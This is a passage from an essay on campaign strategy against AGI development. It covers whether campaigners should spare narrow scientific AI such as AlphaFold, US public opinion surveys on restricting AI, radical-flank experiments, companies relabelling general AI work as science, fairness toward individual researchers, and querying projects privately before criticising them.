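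The argument about prestige fits AlphaFold, whose Nobel Prize may help Google DeepMind recruit for Gemini. But in the earlier worked example, the protein predictor brought AGI only 1.5 days closer, and money and talent accounted for half a day of that. Even if their effect were ten times larger, the total would be 6 days, a quarter of the figure for the reasoning method. A campaigner would have to attack many protein predictors and weather models to achieve as much as they would by stopping one good training method.

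The worry about prestige does support a smaller change in how campaigners talk. They can praise AlphaFold by describing what biologists have done with it, without complimenting the company that also makes Gemini.

### Leaving research alone

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, opposes the US bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, and that a ban would sacrifice much of this because of predictions about what AI might become. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also expects China to keep developing AI, so he thinks a ban would end the US lead without removing the danger.

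Miotti answers part of this, since he exempts AI for science and wants any US ban to come with an international policy. In Persuasion, an online magazine, he argues that governments could monitor compliance with such a policy because almost all of the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer and large data centres are visible from satellites. He concedes that few people in Washington want to cooperate with China, and that better algorithms may make monitoring impossible within a few years.

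His exemption doesn't fully answer Castro, who is talking about the benefits of AI *more* capable than today's. Deciding between them would require knowing how many medical advances need systems beyond the limit a ban would set. Castro names no medicine and gives no estimate, and the evidence from biology is still thin.

A software veteran who replied to Miotti in Persuasion argues that an AI that could help somebody design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against it, perhaps even a universal one. A ban prompted by fear of the virus could therefore also prevent the vaccine. This is a good objection to banning flexible biological models such as Evo 2, but a weaker one to banning superintelligence, unless developing a vaccine turns out to require it.

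The same writer still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems. So people can refuse to campaign against research while supporting strict rules about what companies may release.

### Whether sparing science wins support

Campaigners who praise narrow science usually expect it to make them more popular, and some indirect evidence supports this. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 61% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that they support research involving AI, although only about a quarter thought AI would be very or extremely beneficial for society. A campaign against AI research in general would therefore start with most Americans disagreeing with it.

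Medicine is a less safe choice than campaigners might assume. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes people as open to AI's medical benefits but wary of its wider harms to society. But a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found Americans divided about AI's impact on health care. Some people may hear "health care" and think of an insurer's software rather than a new drug, so campaigners would do better to name a particular use, such as breast screening.

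The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, has the clearest comparison of different levels of AI. It covers two kinds of general AI. The survey describes expert-level AI, which is close to AGI, as working autonomously and matching skilled experts at a wide range of tasks. It describes superhuman AI as significantly exceeding the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds figures from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary of the same survey.

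| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it now (includes "never") | 57% | 64% |
| Most popular reason to develop it | Curing diseases (83%) | Solving all major scientific challenges (67%) |

People are more willing to permanently rule out superhuman AI than AGI, but overall opposition differs by only seven points. Campaigning against superintelligence alone, rather than AGI, would therefore add fewer supporters than one might expect.

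Campaigners who talk about cures should also worry about the 83% who considered curing diseases a good reason to develop *expert-level* AI. If a campaign praises AI for medicine without saying which AI it means, companies building AGI can use the same message. "AlphaFold helps biologists and isn't a step towards AGI" is much harder for them to use than "AI will cure diseases".

Support for restricting AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, in which 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. But when voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. When the alternative to the same ban was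 no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

Part of the gap comes from the format, since people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody offers an alternative. The ban in the survey is also broader than Miotti's, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Even so, the result suggests that many people who appear to support prohibition would settle for strict rules. A moderate version of the fourth position, with regulation but no campaign against research, may be closer to public opinion than any of the others.

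These surveys have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels. None asked respondents about narrow AI and superintelligence side by side, or tested whether a message that praises narrow scientific AI persuades more people than one that doesn't.

A simple experiment could test directly whether praising narrow science wins support. Researchers could show everyone the same argument against AGI, give a randomly chosen half an extra paragraph praising AlphaFold, and compare support for the campaign. If about 60% supported it without the paragraph, they would need roughly 4,200 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of three percentage points. A well-funded campaign could afford that. Until somebody runs the experiment, the best reason not to criticise narrow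 science is that opposing it does little to delay AGI, which is true whether or not praising it wins support.

### Whether harsh critics help moderates

Campaigners also disagree about whether people who want to stop all AI research help or harm those who want to stop only AGI. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

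*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate change with 1,656. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone. The researchers randomly varied the first group's aims and tactics. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

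The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| First group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points on the 7-point scale and 3.8 points on the 100-point scale, averaged over both kinds of aims. Both effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates. The radical groups themselves lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the first group by about one point on the 7-point scale, and radical aims cut it by nearly two.

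Someone who writes essays demanding an end to all AI research has radical aims but ordinary tactics. In the experiments, groups like this lost support without clearly helping anyone else. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is harshly worded, but an open letter is a mild tactic compared with throwing stones. The experiments therefore give very little reason to expect that people who exempt no AI research will win Miotti support by making him look moderate.

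Simpson and colleagues point out that their design probably favoured a contrast between the two groups, because participants read about them within minutes of each other. In real life, people may remember only that "the activists" did something outrageous. Simpson and colleagues also warn that opponents can cancel the benefit by persuading the public that the groups are the same.

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* divides people worried about AI into a camp that supports Anthropic and a camp that wants to stop the race, then argues that both want to take power from ordinary people. It also treats the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as one bloc, although their proposals differ. The leaders of all three signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* alongside leaders of PauseAI, which makes it easier to lump them together. Simpson and colleagues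 expected moderates to benefit more if they openly kept their distance from radicals. A joint letter may attract more attention, but moderates who sign one with radicals give up that advantage.

Later studies broadly agree that a radical flank can help moderates, though not always. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in a study about sustainable food at a British university and to 455 people in a study about fracking in the United States. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates in the food study, but only lowered support for the radicals in the fracking study. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the fracking protesters' tactics.

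One survey is closer to real politics. It covered 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, within two weeks. But nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the blockade, so the link may have other causes.

There is stronger evidence that radicals damage their own causes. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, by Willer and two other researchers, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the causes behind it. None of this research is about AI. A moderate AI group has no good evidence that encouraging extreme protest would help, and there is also a moral case against violence.

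### Relabelling on both sides

If campaigners promise to leave science alone, companies will have a reason to call their work science. A developer could describe a new reasoning method as mathematics research, or launch a general agent as a laboratory assistant. It could also say it is working only on ordinary capabilities, not AGI. Someone on an AI safety forum predicts that everyone will keep saying this until it is too late to stop.

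Miotti describes superintelligence partly as AI that no human can control. Under that definition, a company could claim that its model doesn't count, however capable it is, because it has an off switch. This claim is harder to make if campaigners define their target by what it can do, for example by its performance against the best experts in most fields. They can still argue separately about whether anyone controls it.

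Critics can also mislabel work. Someone who dislikes image generators because they compete with illustrators may be tempted to call these programs a step towards AGI. There may be good reasons to oppose the programs, but critics should give those reasons without appealing to AGI. If campaigners call every unpopular use of AI a step towards AGI, readers will have less reason to believe them when they say it about automated AI research.

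Job titles are no more reliable than slogans because, as one forum participant remarks, anyone can put "working on AGI" on a CV in two minutes. The participant suggests looking at how researchers choose what to try, since adjusting known algorithms to gain a few points on a benchmark is less worrying than exploring new ones that might work everywhere. This is a reasonable clue, but it would be hard for an outsider to check and would still miss accidental spillovers like the transformer.

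Outsiders can ask a company for more specific evidence:

- **Which model does the system run on, and did the project change it?** A chemistry program that only pays to use Gemini contributes much less than one whose training improves Gemini.
- **How did the model score outside its field before and after training?** A large gain in programming from a project described as mathematics would be strong evidence that the label is incomplete.
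- **Do the company's general-purpose teams use the method, code or data?** A dated, written answer is useful, because people can compare it with later papers.
- **What has the company told investors?** Securities law punishes companies for misleading them, which makes a filing better evidence than an advertisement. Anthropic's "virtuous cycle" came from such a filing.

Companies sometimes have legitimate reasons not to answer. For example, Anthropic's redactions to METR's report may have kept competitors from going faster, which opponents of AGI should welcome. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence of spillover, but it leaves the company with no support for its claim that a project is harmless. An independent auditor could examine confidential answers and publish only a verdict.

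Critics should also say what they mean by AGI, how they expect the project to contribute to it, and what result would change their minds. Pointing out that a project uses neural networks answers none of these questions, because AI for breast screening uses them too.

### Individual researchers

Criticism of a company easily turns into criticism of whoever works there, and where people work reveals little about their views. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Of the total, 267 signed anonymously, so some of the people most worried about the pace of AI can't say so publicly under their own names.

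Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. If campaigners treat all the staff as opponents, employees with doubts are less likely to talk to them.

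It is fairer to hold people responsible according to what they could decide and foresee. A chief executive who announces a race to superintelligence has chosen it and can defend the choice in public. A junior engineer who sped up one kernel may not know where the company will use it. The inventors of the transformer could not have known that it would outlast nearly every rival design. Someone who publishes a reasoning method today has far more evidence that it will spread to general models, and can fairly expect questions about it. Even then, critics can name the paper and explain what is wrong with publishing it without encouraging strangers to contact its youngest author.

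### Asking privately first

When a project is hard to classify, asking a few questions privately can prevent an unfair attack. Suppose four of ten borderline projects really do speed up general AI. A critic who denounces all ten is wrong about six. If the critic first writes privately to all ten, and the answers clear three of the harmless projects, the critic denounces seven and is wrong about three. The share of mistakes falls from 60% to 43%.

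The gain is smaller if companies can avoid criticism by giving misleading answers. If such an answer also cleared one of the four harmful projects, half of the remaining criticisms would be mistakes. Critics should therefore ask for evidence they can check, such as test scores, rather than assurances.

A private conversation can also improve the criticism. The forum participant who made the remark about CVs warns that leading AI researchers who meet only people repeating slogans will learn to treat every critic as a rival in a power struggle and stop listening to arguments. A biologist who gets a precise question about reused training code has a reason to answer, and may know of a spillover that no outsider has noticed.

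Asking privately is of little use when the answer is already public. OpenAI has said that it aims to build AGI, so a critic doesn't need to ask the company whether its main models are general. Delay can also do harm, because nobody can take back a published method. A critic can reasonably allow a month for a reply about a project that has been running for years. If a company plans to publish a powerful method next week, it makes more sense to ask today and go public in two days, stating which facts are still unknown.
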